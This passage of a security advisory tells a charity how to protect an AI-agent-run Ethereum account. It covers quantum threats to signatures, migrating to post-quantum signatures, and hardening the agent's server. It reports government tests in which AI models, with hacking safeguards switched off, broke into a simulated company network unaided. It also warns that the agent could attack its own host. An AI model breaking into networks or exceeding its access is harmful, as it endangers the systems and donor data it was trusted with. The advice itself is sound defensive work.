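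Ethereum accounts use elliptic-curve signatures. The owner's private key is a secret number d, and the public key is Q = d × G, where G is a fixed point on a curve called secp256k1. Computing Q from d is easy, but the signatures are secure only as long as nobody can compute d from Q.

*Is Ethereum Quantum Resistant?* (Daodu, 2026) reports a more specific warning, issued on 6 December by researchers at the Ethereum Foundation, which funds much of Ethereum's development. The researchers consider another curve, BN254, insecure even against ordinary computers. Some applications use BN254 for compact proofs that a transaction is valid. The Foundation advised users of one of these, the privacy service Tornado Cash, to withdraw their money in the coming weeks, but gave no date by which an attack might become possible.

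The Foundation says ether and tokens in ordinary wallets "are not affected and need no action." BN254 has extra mathematical structure that these proofs need and account signatures don't, so a weakness in BN254 doesn't necessarily extend to the curve used for signatures. The charity's account doesn't use BN254. But if the account is on a network built on top of Ethereum, staff should ask the operator whether the network uses it, because the Foundation told such networks to review their security.

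The computers that maintain Ethereum use another kind of signature to agree on the ledger. Halvorsen (2026) reports in *Buterin* that Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin no longer considers this kind of signature comfortably safe. The charity can't fix this in its own account.

If a thief learned to compute private keys from public ones, they could compute all three of the charity's staff keys, so neither extra signatures nor hardware wallets would help. The thief could then propose a withdrawal and block the employees' attempts to cancel it. The payment limits would still apply to a forged session key.

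### Changing the signature scheme

A smart-contract account can change its signature scheme without changing its address, because its own code decides which signatures to accept. In the charity's account, this is one line of `validateUserOp`. A careful change would take four steps:

1. The developer adds a contract that checks signatures under the new scheme.
2. Each employee creates a new key, and the account records its public half.
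3. For a trial period, the account requires both an old and a new signature on every request.
4. Staff remove the old keys.

Step 3 protects the charity if the new scheme proves weak. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. No production system used HAWK.

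The new signatures are also much larger. An ordinary Ethereum signature is 65 bytes, while one from the smallest version of ML-DSA, a NIST standard, is 2,420 bytes. At Ethereum's usual charge of 16 units of gas per byte, submitting one costs about 39,000 units, close to the cost of Ghosh's post-condition tests. Checking the signature adds to that, but a charity that pays a few invoices a week could afford it.

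An ordinary account converted under EIP-7702 can still be controlled with its original key, so its owner has to move the money to a new account or wait for Ethereum to change. EconoTimes' *Ethereum Researcher Justin Drake Says AI Could Weaken Cryptography Within Months* (2026) describes a proposed upgrade that would replace the signatures used by both accounts and the network. Daodu gives the end of 2027 as a goal for post-quantum protection, but EconoTimes' *Ethereum Researcher Flags AI Risk to Bitcoin, Ethereum Security* (2026) gives mid-2028.

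The charity should test the change of scheme now, on the copy of its account. If staff first try it after someone has published an attack, the 48-hour delay on code changes will slow their response.

### The computer that runs the agent

The agent's server holds the session key, the inbox and perhaps the donor list. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) recently tested how well models can break into Zero Energy, a simulated company network it built with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Security specialists had reviewed the design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of these OpenAI models broke in on every completed run without human help, whereas the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

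Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the newer model succeeded 12 out of 12 times. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, no security team was watching the network, and a set-up mistake gave the models extra access at the start. In September, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the same model did not succeed against fully hardened targets. The two tests used different targets, so their results don't directly contradict each other, and the extra access may explain part of the difference.

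A small charity's server is likely to be easier to break into than Zero Energy, and few charities have anyone watching their servers at night. The charity should therefore plan for an attacker who controls the server completely. The contract would still limit payments, but the attacker could read every donor record stored in plain text on the server and send suppliers orders from the agent's address.

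The agent could also attack the server if it can run programs there. Staff can reduce both risks by running the agent on a machine used for nothing else, blocking every network connection it doesn't need, and keeping staff keys and the donor database elsewhere. The tester should then log in with the agent's own access and try to reach the office network, the donor database and an outside website. An alarm should reach an employee's phone within minutes, because a weekly check of the logs would come too late to stop an attack that takes five hours.
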